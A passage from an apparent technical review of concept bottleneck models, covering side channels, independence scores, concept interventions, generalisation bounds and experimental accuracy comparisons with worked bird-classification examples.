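Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is the corresponding sum for unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and ε is the remainder, h − k − u. The three terms therefore always add up to the original hidden state h, so the module excludes no rules. It adds an exact division of each logit into contributions from k, u and ε.

On average, 87.6% of the logits' magnitude came from concepts, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. In a smaller model, removing ε lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations of a text, from about 36% to 31%. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept ε. They also report that the module does not become a greater burden as the model grows. This is encouraging for adding concept labels to large models, but it doesn't show that a language model could do without the side channel.

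### Learned rule selectors

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) proposes a side channel that is easier to interpret. Its memory reasoner has a rulebook, a short list of learned rules. Each rule requires some concepts to be present and others to be absent, and ignores the rest. A neural network called the selector takes each image as input and picks one rule. The model answers yes if the predicted concepts satisfy that rule and no if they don't.

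They prove that this model can match any yes-or-no classifier, whatever its concepts. The theorem asks for more than three rules, but the proof needs only these:

- "always true", which treats every concept as irrelevant
- "all concepts present"
- "all concepts absent"

To answer yes, the selector picks "always true". To answer no, it has to pick a rule that fails for this input. "All concepts present" fails if at least one concept is absent, and "all concepts absent" fails if every concept is present. No single rule fails for every input, because a rule can't require the same concept to be both present and absent, so the selector has to choose based on the input. It can do this because it reads the same image as the concept encoder.

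For the invented birds, the selector can pick "always true" for the 150 birds of species A, "all concepts absent" for the 100 birds of species B with both properties, and "all concepts present" for the other 750. The model then labels all 1,000 birds correctly.

These rules explain very little. For a bird of species A, the rule mentions no concepts. For one of the 100, the stated reason for answering no is that the bird has at least one of the two properties, which is equally true of the 150. The selector actually decides from tail length, which the rule does not show. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that with these rules the selector "simply becomes a proxy for" the label.

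The rulebook is also meant to allow verification before deployment, by proving that a property holds whichever rule the selector picks. With these three rules, nothing can be proved about how the label depends on the concepts, because every combination of concept values allows either label.

Other rulebooks guarantee more. Suppose the only two rules are "yellow bill and striped wings" and "yellow bill without striped wings". These guarantee that the model never predicts species A for a bird that it scores as lacking a yellow bill. The model can still label all 1,000 birds correctly if the selector picks the second rule for the 100 birds and the first for all the others, but the rules still don't explain how it told the 150 birds from the 100.

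To discourage empty rules, Debot and colleagues train the model to prefer rules that resemble the concept values of the inputs they apply to, but only for inputs whose answer is yes. The theorem still holds because this is only a preference in training. An expert can also edit the rulebook by hand, for example to prevent a rule from requiring a particular concept, and this does restrict the model.

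### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra describe all these designs with one formula. If c is the list of concept values and z is whatever passes through the side channel, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c, z)

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. To switch the side channel off, they replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. The prediction then depends on the input only through the concepts.

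| Design | What z contains | Rules from concepts to labels with the channel off |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, neural-network head | Free units | Any |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors per concept | Any |
| Hybrid, linear head | Free units | Linear only |
| Deep concept reasoner | A rule written for each input | Linear only |
| Memory reasoner | A choice of rule | Limited by the number of rules |

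The sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the side channel is switched off. At 100%, the channel never changes the label.

The score limits how much accuracy a side channel can add. Whenever the full model is right and switching the channel off leaves its answer unchanged, the switched-off model is right too. If the full model has accuracy a and score s, the switched-off model therefore has accuracy of at least a + s − 1. It also can't exceed B, the best accuracy that the concept values allow, so

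a − B ≤ 1 − s

For each percentage point by which a model's accuracy exceeds what the concepts allow (B), its independence score falls at least one point below 100%. For the birds, B is 90% with exact concepts, so a model that labels every bird correctly can have an independence score of at most 90%.

A high score can be misleading when one class is common. Suppose a model copies the label into a single free unit, 1 for species A and 0 for species B, and gives the concepts no weight. Switching the channel off replaces this unit with its average, 0.15, and the model predicts species B for every bird. This changes 150 of the 1,000 predictions, so the model scores 85% even though it doesn't use its concepts. The score needs a baseline, such as the share of the most common label. Debot and Marra use a stricter version of the score for a task with very unbalanced classes.

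They also understate the uncertainty of the score. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a score measured on n test cases differs from the true one by ε or more:

probability ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Their example is a measured score of 60% on 1,000 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. But setting the bound to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the interval should run from about 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of ±2 points would require about 4,600 test cases.

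### Scores of existing models

Debot and Marra tested five designs on celebrity faces and on adding two digits. They rounded the concept scores to yes or no to prevent leakage. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even those with neural-network heads on the digit task, where the head could have computed the sum from the concepts alone.

The low scores may somewhat exaggerate the models' reliance on the side channel. Switching off an embedding side channel meant replacing it with its average over the training data. The head may never have received such a vector before, so some predictions could change for that reason alone. Models trained with the penalty described below had a learned replacement instead, which gave them an advantage in the comparison.

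The penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the difference between the predictions with the side channel on and off. Adding this term raised the scores substantially and made the models more responsive to interventions. On the digit task, models with neural-network heads became accurate without using the side channel.

On the faces, more independence generally meant less accuracy, but small gains in independence lowered accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, against 84.94% for the most accurate one without it. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed units without the penalty, whereas the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair when it was used. The improvement at this 0.2-point loss was only partial, and heavier penalties reduced accuracy further. An older method, which randomly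 switches the channel off during training, improved the scores less.

### Readable information and readable functions

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on information that people can understand, which here means the concepts. A model has functional interpretability if people can follow the function, such as a linear layer or a short list of rules, that turns the head's inputs into a label.

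People can understand a model's function without understanding the information it uses, or the reverse. If a free unit contains the label and a linear head copies it, the function is clear but the information is not. A large neural network that predicts from the concepts, with a side channel that carries nothing, uses information people can understand, but they can't understand its function.

Simplifying the head that predicts the label from the concepts can make a model rely more on its side channel, even when the concepts determine the label. A linear head can't compute exclusive-or from two concepts alone, but it can add two extra values from a side channel, "first concept only" and "second concept only", to get the answer. The side channel then contains no information beyond the concepts, but it performs a hidden calculation that the head can't do.

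A low independence score therefore doesn't show that concepts are missing, because a side channel can make up for accuracy lost to a limited head as well as accuracy lost to incomplete concepts. Removing all concept information from the side channel wouldn't help here either, since the linear head then couldn't compute exclusive-or.

Linear heads had the same problem on the digit task. So did the memory reasoner, even though several rules together can express more than a linear head. It was either accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts, it was almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent, so the architecture could represent good rules that ordinary training had failed to find.

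### Interventions with a side channel

Correcting a concept normally leaves the side channel unchanged. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by modelling the concept logits and the free units together as one bell-shaped distribution. When a person corrects a concept, the model also shifts the free units that tend to vary with it. The table compares this model with the same design without free units. The animal dataset, AwA2, has 50 classes.

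| Dataset | Concepts | No free units | With free units | Network without concepts | Linear classifier on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 112 | 71.3% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Birds | 22 | 49.0% | 68.2% | 64.8% | 84.9% |
| Animals | 85 | 91.9% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Animals | 9 | 68.4% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 76.2% |

The free units added less than a point with full concept sets but 23 points with nine animal concepts. The larger gain put the model well above a linear classifier on the true concepts, so the free units must have supplied information that those concepts lack.

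For the birds with 22 concepts, by contrast, the true concepts alone identify 84.9% of the species, more than any of the models did, so missing concepts can't be the main reason for the 49.0%. The encoder's mistakes are a more likely cause, and the free units probably compensated for many of them.

Marcou and colleagues found that, under ordinary training, correcting concepts raised accuracy with 20 free units but barely changed it with 500. With 500 units, correction helped only when they added an intervention loss, which is the task loss computed after true values replace all the predicted concepts.

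Espinosa Zarlenga, who proposed this loss, argues that a model trained with it uses its concepts much as a model without a side channel does. On the bird dataset with 22 concepts, he listed the five largest head weights for each species in a hybrid model with 500 free units and in an independently trained bottleneck model. The lists shared 4.31 entries on average, compared with 2.01 when the hybrid model was trained without the intervention loss. Two independently trained bottleneck models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45.

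This is good evidence that the same concepts matter in both models, but not that the side channel has little effect. Hundreds of small weights on free units can together outweigh five large ones. If switching off the side channel erased the hybrid model's 26-point lead over the independent model, at least a quarter of the hybrid model's predictions would have to change.

Corrections can even make predictions worse. Suppose a model grades knee X-rays by adding a bone-spur score to a number from the side channel. The encoder misses a spur, but the side channel has learned to add the missing point. When a radiologist corrects the bone-spur score, the model counts the spur twice. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model is arbitrarily close to meeting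 Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage.

They also measured the harm in hybrid models of the bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average task loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the sequences the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding a penalty for every correction that increased the loss lowered this share to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, with the largest increase in a sequence averaging 0.0054 with the intervention loss alone and 0.0004 with the added penalty. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%.

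## When should a smaller class generalise better?

A side channel lets a model learn rules that the bottleneck excludes. With limited data, the model may generalise better without these extra rules, because each one can fit the training examples by chance.

Suppose that birds have ten yes-or-no properties and that all 1,024 combinations are equally common. Birds with yellow bills are species A and all others are species B, except that the labels are swapped for the one bird in eight with striped wings, a long tail and a crest. One model receives "yellow bill" as its only concept. Its best rule ignores the exception and is wrong 12.5% of the time, but a few dozen examples are enough to find it. A second model receives all ten properties and can learn any rule based on them. Its approximation error is zero, but its predictions are no better than chance for combinations missing from its training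 data.

| Training examples | Average error, one concept | Average error, ten properties |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12.5% | 30.7% |
| 1,420 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5,000 | 12.5% | 0.4% |

Without the exception, the one-concept model would make no errors. The restriction would then help until the second model had seen every combination, and after that it would make no difference.

Dziugaite and colleagues show how each of these outcomes can arise for any restriction. They assume the learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. This rule can be worse than the best one in the class only if the training data make some rules look better or worse than they are. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between any rule's training error and its true error, taken over all rules in the class. Removing rules can't increase this gap, so it never raises the limit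 on estimation error, but it also never lowers the approximation error.

The gap depends on the amount of data and on the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for the first bird model and 1,024 for the second. For a linear head on K frozen concept scores it is at most K + 1, compared with d + 1 for a linear classifier on d independent features. With m examples, the largest gap is at most of the order of

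√(VC dimension / m)

If the number of training examples, m, is far larger than the VC dimension of the full class, estimation error is already small, and restricting the class can only reduce accuracy or leave it about the same. With less data, the smaller class may have a much lower estimation error, which can outweigh the accuracy lost by excluding some rules. Even then, the smaller class may not do better, because a class with an enormous VC dimension can behave like a small one on the inputs that occur in practice. Dziugaite and colleagues think this explains why some papers find a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and others find none.

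Dziugaite and colleagues' argument applies only if the restriction excludes some rules. A trainable linear concept layer with more concepts than classes does not exclude any linear classifiers, so any gain in accuracy must come from the concept labels or from a change in how the network trains. The argument also requires the interpretable rules to be chosen independently of the training examples. Selecting concepts by looking at the training images breaks this condition, and they leave that case as an open problem.

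VC and Rademacher bounds can't show that a large, unrestricted deep network will generalise badly, or that a bottleneck would do better. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that VC bounds are uninformative for models with large hypothesis classes. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, are also uninformative if the class can fit such labels perfectly, as large image networks generally can.

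### Sample sizes for exact concepts

For exact concepts and a simple head, the theory does give usable numbers. Suppose the class H is finite and contains a rule that makes no errors. A rule with a true error above ε fits all of m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule fits them all is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of rules. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, it is enough to have

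m ≥ (ln |H| + ln 20) / 0.05

| Rules the head can express | Number of rules | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Any yes-or-no rule on 5 concepts | 2^32 | 504 |
| Any yes-or-no rule on 10 concepts | 2^1,024 | 14,256 |
| A conjunction on 10 concepts | 3^10 | 280 |

A conjunction is a rule such as "yellow bill and no crest". It has three options for each concept: require it, forbid it or ignore it. Learning a conjunction over ten concepts takes fewer examples than learning an unrestricted head over five, so the form of the head can matter more than the number of concepts. With an unrestricted head, each added concept doubles the number of cells and roughly doubles the number of examples needed. A sixth concept would raise that number from 504 to 948, so it is worth adding only if it lowers approximation error enough to justify the extra examples.

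The bound holds for every possible distribution of birds, so it can overestimate the number of examples needed for a particular one. When all 1,024 combinations are equally common, the coin-tossing model above reaches an average error of 5% after about 2,360 examples, a sixth of the number given by the bound.

These figures exclude the examples needed to learn the concept detectors. They assume that every bird comes with correct concept values, both in training and afterwards. A real model has to recognise a yellow bill from pixels, which may take far more data than learning the head. Errors in the detectors can also cause wrong predictions. If a conjunction uses three concepts and the detector for each is wrong 2% of the time, up to 6% of the predictions can be wrong even when the rule is correct.

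The figures also depend on the concepts being complete. If no rule in the class is perfect, the standard bound on the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best rule is 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For conjunctions on ten concepts, again with ε at 5% and 95% confidence, the bound rises from 280 examples to about 11,740. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that this slower rate can cancel the benefit of a smaller class. A restriction that excludes the only perfect rule raises approximation error and can make the remaining rules harder to tell apart.

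### Interpretable rules can be harder to find

A small class may need few examples and still be impractical to learn. Dziugaite and colleagues take an example from the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, a class of rules for which the answer is yes if at least one of three conjunctions holds. One such rule is "yellow bill and striped wings, or long tail and no crest, or red eyes". There are at most 3^(3K) of these rules on K concepts. With 100 concepts, the bound above requires only about 6,650 examples.

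However, no algorithm can reliably find a low-error rule of this form in time that grows polynomially with the number of concepts, unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists think RP and NP are different, because if they were equal, a huge range of problems that seem to have no fast randomised algorithms would have them.

The task becomes feasible if the learner can write the rule differently. Joining one condition from each of the three conjunctions with "or" gives a clause such as "yellow bill or long tail or red eyes". The original rule holds exactly when every such clause holds. A learner can treat each possible three-condition clause as a new feature, start by requiring all of them, and drop each one that some bird of species A fails to satisfy. This is fast, but the resulting rule may contain thousands of clauses, and with 100 concepts the bound requires more than ten million examples.

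Both forms express the original rule, so both have zero approximation error. Learning the interpretable form takes much less data but far more computation. A similar computational difficulty may be why ordinary training failed to find good rules for the memory reasoner on the digit task.

### Linear networks with labelled concepts

*Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) analyses fully linear networks that learn the concepts and the head together. From a d-dimensional input x, the model predicts K concepts as W_c x and C real-valued outputs as A W_c x.

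They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the true distribution's log-probability exceeds the model's. It covers the outputs and the concepts together, so it isn't a measure of task accuracy. The predictions are Bayesian, meaning that they average over all parameter values in proportion to how plausible the data make them. With n training examples, the expected error is λ/n plus terms that shrink faster. For the full bottleneck, in which every unit of the middle layer has a concept label,

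λ = K(C + d)/2

which is half the number of parameters. If the output is one of C classes, C − 1 replaces C, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

A network without concept labels typically has a λ less than half its parameter count. Its head can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units, so many parameter settings give the same predictions. Concept labels remove this freedom by fixing W_c.

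Hayashi and Sawada compare the bottleneck with a multitask network, which predicts both the concepts and the answer from H unnamed hidden units, rather than predicting the answer from the concepts. They conclude that either can have the lower error, depending on the layer sizes.

However, their proof for the bottleneck requires that no true concept be a weighted sum of the others, a condition the theorem omits. If "wingspan in inches" and "wingspan in centimetres" are both concepts, the head can shift weight from one to the other without changing any prediction. With r independent concepts among the K, λ is (rC + Kd)/2. The table applies this correction and their multitask formula to networks with 50 inputs, 20 concepts and 10 outputs.

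| Network | λ, all 20 concepts independent | λ, only 10 independent |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottleneck | 600 | 550 |
| Multitask, one hidden unit per independent concept | 600 | 350 |
| Multitask, 25 hidden units | 625 | 500 |

When the concepts are independent, the bottleneck is at least as good as the multitask network by this measure. When they overlap, the multitask network can do better because it needs fewer hidden units to represent them all. The concepts in a long list generated by a language model probably overlap a lot.

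Hayashi and Sawada's later paper, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024), considers a middle layer in which only some units have concept labels and the rest are free, as in a hybrid model. They prove that λ is at most the value for an ordinary linear network with just the free units, plus (C + d)/2 for each labelled concept. This bound is never higher than the value for a full bottleneck of the same width.

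In the example, suppose 10 of the 20 units are free and all carry independent information. The limit then falls from 600 to 550. The difference of 50 is half the number of entries in a 10 by 10 matrix, which represents the freedom to mix the free units without changing any prediction.

The paper's subtitle states that the partial model outperforms the full one, but the comparison is uneven because the full model's error includes the error on 20 concepts and the partial model's includes the error on only 10. The partial model's error may be lower just because it has fewer concepts to predict. Hayashi and Sawada note the difference in the number of labels but don't compare the errors on the outputs alone.

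The theorems in both papers assume that the true relationship is a linear network of the same kind as the model. This makes the approximation error zero, so the results can't show how much error an incomplete concept set adds. They also describe Bayesian averaging in the limit of large samples, whereas most practical models are single networks trained by gradient descent. Neither paper tests its formulas numerically.

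### Semantic parts and intermediate steps

Meaningful intermediate parts may also reduce the data needed to verify a system. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) makes this case for self-driving cars, where the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. Distinguishing a failure rate of ε from 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε test cases, because a much smaller test would probably contain no failures at either rate. This holds for any system that can be tested only as a whole.

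If a system fails only when three parts all fail on the same input, and each part fails independently once in a million cases, the system fails with probability 10^−18. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow some dependence: a part's failure probability can rise by a factor c when earlier parts have failed. With c = 1.1, the upper limit on the system's failure probability is still about 1.3 × 10^−18. By their formula, about 16 million test cases in which no part fails are enough to certify all three parts' failure rates with 95% confidence, whereas testing the whole system directly would need something like 10^18 cases.

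The main question is whether c is close to 1. It may not be, since heavy rain may degrade a camera and another sensor at the same time. c is hard to measure because that requires enough cases in which several parts fail together, and such cases almost never occur. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the value of c as prior knowledge about the system.

Their argument also depends on redundancy, which most concept bottlenecks lack. A conjunction can fail when any one of its concepts is wrong, so the detectors' error rates add up instead of multiplying. Their bound for the whole system also includes the probability that it fails when every part works, which they assume is close to zero. In a concept model, incomplete concepts cause this kind of failure, and it can be common.

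Labels for intermediate steps can also reduce the training data needed. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies models that apply one rule T times, each time to the input and everything produced so far. Only the last output counts as the answer. If the rule comes from a class with VC dimension D, learning from answers alone can require a number of examples proportional to D × T, and for some classes no learning method avoids this. When the training data include every step, a number proportional to D × log T is enough, because each example contains T applications of the same rule. Including the steps can also make it computationally feasible to find a good rule.

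A concept bottleneck benefits less from this result because it has only two steps, and its encoder and head are different functions. Joshi and colleagues note that without a shared rule, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to T even when the steps are visible. For finite classes, their guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of rules and is the same whether or not the steps are visible.

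In their setting, extra labels never weaken the guarantee, because a rule that fits every step also fits the answers. But a bottleneck model has to predict the concepts to reach the answer, and the concepts can be harder to learn than the answer itself. Suppose the label is whether a bird has a yellow bill, and the two concepts are "carries a certain gene" and "has either that gene or a yellow bill, but not both". The concepts are complete, since the label is their exclusive-or. A network without concepts only has to detect a colour, while a bottleneck trained on exact concept labels has to predict from a photograph whether the bird carries the gene.

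An expert's list of concepts may well include properties that are hard to see in a photograph, even when an easier cue would identify the species.

### A bound for compressed concepts

Some recent work tightens a soft bottleneck by penalising the information in its concept scores, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* includes a theorem that such a model should generalise better. The theorem uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which measures how far training moves a model instead of counting the rules it can express. Let P be a distribution over parameter values fixed before training, and let Q be the distribution that training produces. With N examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

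true loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, and it is small when the two distributions are similar. The paper argues that penalising the information that concept scores carry about the input, with weight β, also keeps Q closer to P. This lowers the square-root term but may raise the training loss. The theorem gives an advantage only if

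β < 1 / (2√(2N(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ))))

where Q now belongs to the model without the penalty. The bird dataset has 4,796 training images. Even if KL(Q‖P) were zero, β would have to be below about 0.0018 at 95% confidence, and any real training makes the limit lower still. The main experiments used β = 0.5, more than 250 times too large for the theorem to give any advantage.

The theorem has problems even for a tiny β. It compares upper bounds on the loss, and a model with a lower bound need not have a lower loss. The proof relies on the concept scores containing no more information than the parameters do, but reducing the information in the scores doesn't necessarily reduce the information in the parameters. This type of bound also requires a loss with a fixed maximum, which the cross-entropy losses in the proof don't have.

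The measured results are mixed. The table shows class accuracy with two versions of the penalty, one based on a simplified bound and the other on a direct estimate of the information. The third dataset, aPY, has 32 classes of everyday objects and animals.

| Model and dataset | No penalty | Simplified | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, birds | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Yes-or-no, independent, birds | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
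| Soft, joint, aPY | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Yes-or-no, independent, AwA2 | 83.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| Autoregressive, AwA2 | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |

The gains on the birds and aPY look real, but compression may not be their cause. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 changed accuracy on the birds by less than a percentage point. In the soft joint model, the penalised versions ended up with more information about the input than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what the theorem's argument requires. The paper suggests that the ordinary model discards useful information along with the noise. This is plausible, but it would mean that the benefit comes from keeping more information, not from a tighter bottleneck.

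The penalised models also have extra layers and add random noise to the concept scores, and either difference could affect accuracy without any penalty. Training time had a larger effect than the penalty did. Ten times as many passes through the bird data raised the ordinary soft joint model's accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the penalty then added 1.1 to 1.5 points.

Training can change how well a model generalises even when its hypothesis class stays the same. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) adds a penalty that encourages the encoder's internal filters to form groups with similar activity. In single runs on the birds with only 10% of the concept labels, the model with this penalty kept 92% of its species accuracy, while the ordinary bottleneck model kept 16%. The two models have the same architecture, so a bound based only on the size of the hypothesis class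 would be the same for both.

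## What do experiments show about accuracy?

Most experiments compare a bottleneck model with a standard network that learns only from class labels. The bottleneck model also learns from concept labels, which describe each image in more detail. If it is more accurate, the concept labels could be the reason, and the bottleneck itself might even have reduced accuracy. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a control model that learns from the same concept labels but doesn't have to predict the class from its concept scores.

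Koh and colleagues included such a control in their original experiments. Their multitask network predicts the concepts alongside the final answer, but its answer doesn't depend on those predictions. They also trained two standard networks, one with a layer of K units where the bottleneck would be and one without it. The X-ray errors in the table are root-mean-square errors for grades from 0 to 3.

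| Model | Learns from concept labels? | Predicts only from concept scores? | X-ray error | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard, with a layer of K units | No | No | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard, without that layer | No | No | 0.443 | 17.3% |
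| Multitask | Yes | No | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The narrow layer made almost no difference by itself. On the X-rays, the bottleneck models had lower errors than the standard networks, with the best reaching 0.418 compared with 0.443. But the multitask network, which learned from concept labels without a bottleneck, reached 0.425. The remaining difference of 0.007 is within the variation between training runs, so the labels could explain nearly all of the bottleneck models' advantage.

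The joint bottleneck model's error rate in classifying bird species was 2.4 percentage points higher than that of a standard network of the same width, and 3.7 points higher than that of the multitask network. The usual comparison, with the standard network, therefore understates how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy, because the concept labels make up for part of the loss.

Wrong concept predictions are the likely cause of the loss on the birds. Marcou and colleagues' linear classifier identified every species from the true values of the 112 concepts, so neither missing concepts nor the linear head can explain the loss. The bottleneck models got 3.1% to 3.4% of the concepts wrong on average, which is three or four per photograph. Ordinary training is worse at finding these concepts. Linear detectors that Koh and colleagues trained on the standard network's internal features got 9.3% of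 them wrong.

### Linear classifiers on the same features

Many recent methods build on frozen features, so a linear classifier on the same features is a natural comparison. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine bottleneck methods and a linear classifier on identical CLIP features across 11 image datasets. The table gives averages over the datasets for seven of the methods. PS-CBM is the paper's own method. DN-CBM finds directions in the features automatically and then names them, and DCBM takes its concepts from segments of images.

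| Method | Average number of concepts | Average accuracy | Difference from linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | 545 | 78.4% | +2.2 |
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 76.3% | 0.0 |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 75.8% | −0.4 |
| LaBo | 7,900 | 75.1% | −1.2 |
| Label-free | 718 | 72.2% | −4.1 |
| Res-CBM | 291 | 71.8% | −4.5 |
| DCBM | 2,048 | 70.6% | −5.7 |

The number of concepts explains little of the difference in accuracy. VLG-CBM and the label-free method use about the same number, but their accuracies differ by almost four points. DCBM uses 2,048 concepts and is the least accurate.

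If PS-CBM's concept layer is a single matrix, as is usual, the model can't express more rules than the linear classifier, so its higher accuracy must come from training. PS-CBM gets its concepts from the language model GPT-4o, which receives example images of each class, and its concept labels from a second version of CLIP, while the linear classifier learns from class labels alone. PS-CBM also penalises large and nonzero weights in the head, which may reduce overfitting.

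Gong and colleagues found a similarly small gap of 0.4 points between their concept-based method and a linear classifier. A well-designed bottleneck on frozen features now seems to lose little or no accuracy compared with a linear classifier on the same features, at least when the head can use many concepts. But a linear classifier is itself a restricted model, and fine-tuning the whole network is sometimes more accurate than either.

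### Missing concepts and wrong predictions

With real data, it is hard to tell whether a bottleneck model fails because its concept list is incomplete or because it predicts the listed concepts incorrectly. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using images of invented robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts with two variants each, and the researchers choose the rule that links the parts to the type.

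The foot, one of the relevant parts, is either flat or pointy, with five subtypes of each. The training data contain only six of the ten subtypes, but the test data contain all ten. One bottleneck model has the seven concepts that the rule uses, including "pointy feet". Another replaces "pointy feet" with the six foot subtypes in the training images, which gives it twelve concepts that annotators might have listed after looking at those images. The table shows accuracy before and after a perfectly informed person corrects every concept.

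| Model | Concepts as predicted | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | about 88% | – |
| Bottleneck, concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Bottleneck, concepts from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |

With the right concepts, the bottleneck model is at first less accurate than the unrestricted network, but correcting its wrong concept predictions adds 7.5 points and makes it more accurate. The initial deficit therefore comes from those wrong predictions. Much of it is due to a single concept, whether the robot has knees, which the model detects no better than chance.

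The bottleneck model with the other concept list is still less accurate than the unrestricted network, even after every correction. For the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar foot, all six foot concepts are correctly "no", whether the foot is flat or pointy. Two of these robots that differ only in foot shape therefore have identical concept values, so no head can tell them apart. Accuracy is 77% on these robots and 92% on the others. With the concepts from the rule, it is 91% on robots with an unfamiliar foot and 93% on the others.

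A side channel could in principle supply the missing foot shape, but none of the three designs that had one beat the unrestricted network, even with perfect corrections. The concept embedding model encoded foot shape, but in an unusable form. A detector trained on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered their foot shape with 99% accuracy, while one trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. Removing the concept terms from the energy-based model's loss raised its accuracy by 8 points. So concept labels can harm a model if learning an incomplete list of concepts makes its internal features less informative.

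Automatically produced concepts gave worse results. When CLIP labelled the twelve concepts, the label-free bottleneck model reached 71.9% accuracy, but correcting every concept to its true value lowered this to 53.6%. Rounding the model's own concept predictions to yes or no caused a similar drop, even though rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present. The model had relied on leakage, so 71.9% overstates its accuracy from the concepts alone.

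*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) ran a rougher version of the same test on real datasets. It trained models on the full concept lists for the bird and animal photographs, then on a random quarter of the bird concepts and a random tenth of the animal concepts.

| Dataset and concepts | Network without concepts | Joint bottleneck | Concept embedding model |
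|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, all 112 | 71.2% | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| Birds, a quarter | 71.4% | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Animals, all 85 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Animals, a tenth | 89.3% | 76.3% | 90.1% |

The bottleneck's accuracy was within two points of the unrestricted network's when it used the full lists of concepts. It fell 13 to 15 points behind when the lists were short, even though it predicted the remaining concepts almost as well as before.

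For the birds, wrong predictions probably matter more than missing concepts. A quarter of the list is 28 concepts, and in Marcou and colleagues' experiment the true values of only 22 identified 84.9% of the species. A long list is partly redundant, so correct concepts can outweigh a wrong one, but this happens less with a short list. For the animals, the true values of nine concepts gave 76.2%, close to the bottleneck's accuracy here, so missing concepts are probably the main cause of the lost accuracy.

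The concept embedding model was more accurate than the unrestricted network in all four rows. Its side channel lets it bypass the named concepts where they are insufficient, and it still benefits from the concept labels in training.

Two other results show that the missing concepts that matter most are those specific to a single class. Zhao and colleagues limited how many such concepts each class could have. Accuracy rose sharply when they allowed one per class and levelled off after two. *AnyBottle* (2026) adds concepts in rounds, wherever the bottleneck model's predictions still differ from those of an unrestricted "teacher" network. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, because they added concepts that define whole classes. The final models matched or exceeded the teacher's accuracy on six image datasets, with far fewer concepts than earlier methods used.

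### Weak heads

A sparse head is easier to read, but it can reduce accuracy much more than the concept layer does. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), lets us compare the two drops in accuracy on the same features.

Their method places images and concepts in hyperbolic space, where the room available grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, which have many more specific concepts than general ones. Each concept has a cone, wide for a general concept such as "animal" and narrow for a specific one such as "dog". The score of a concept is

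max(0, η − φ/ω)

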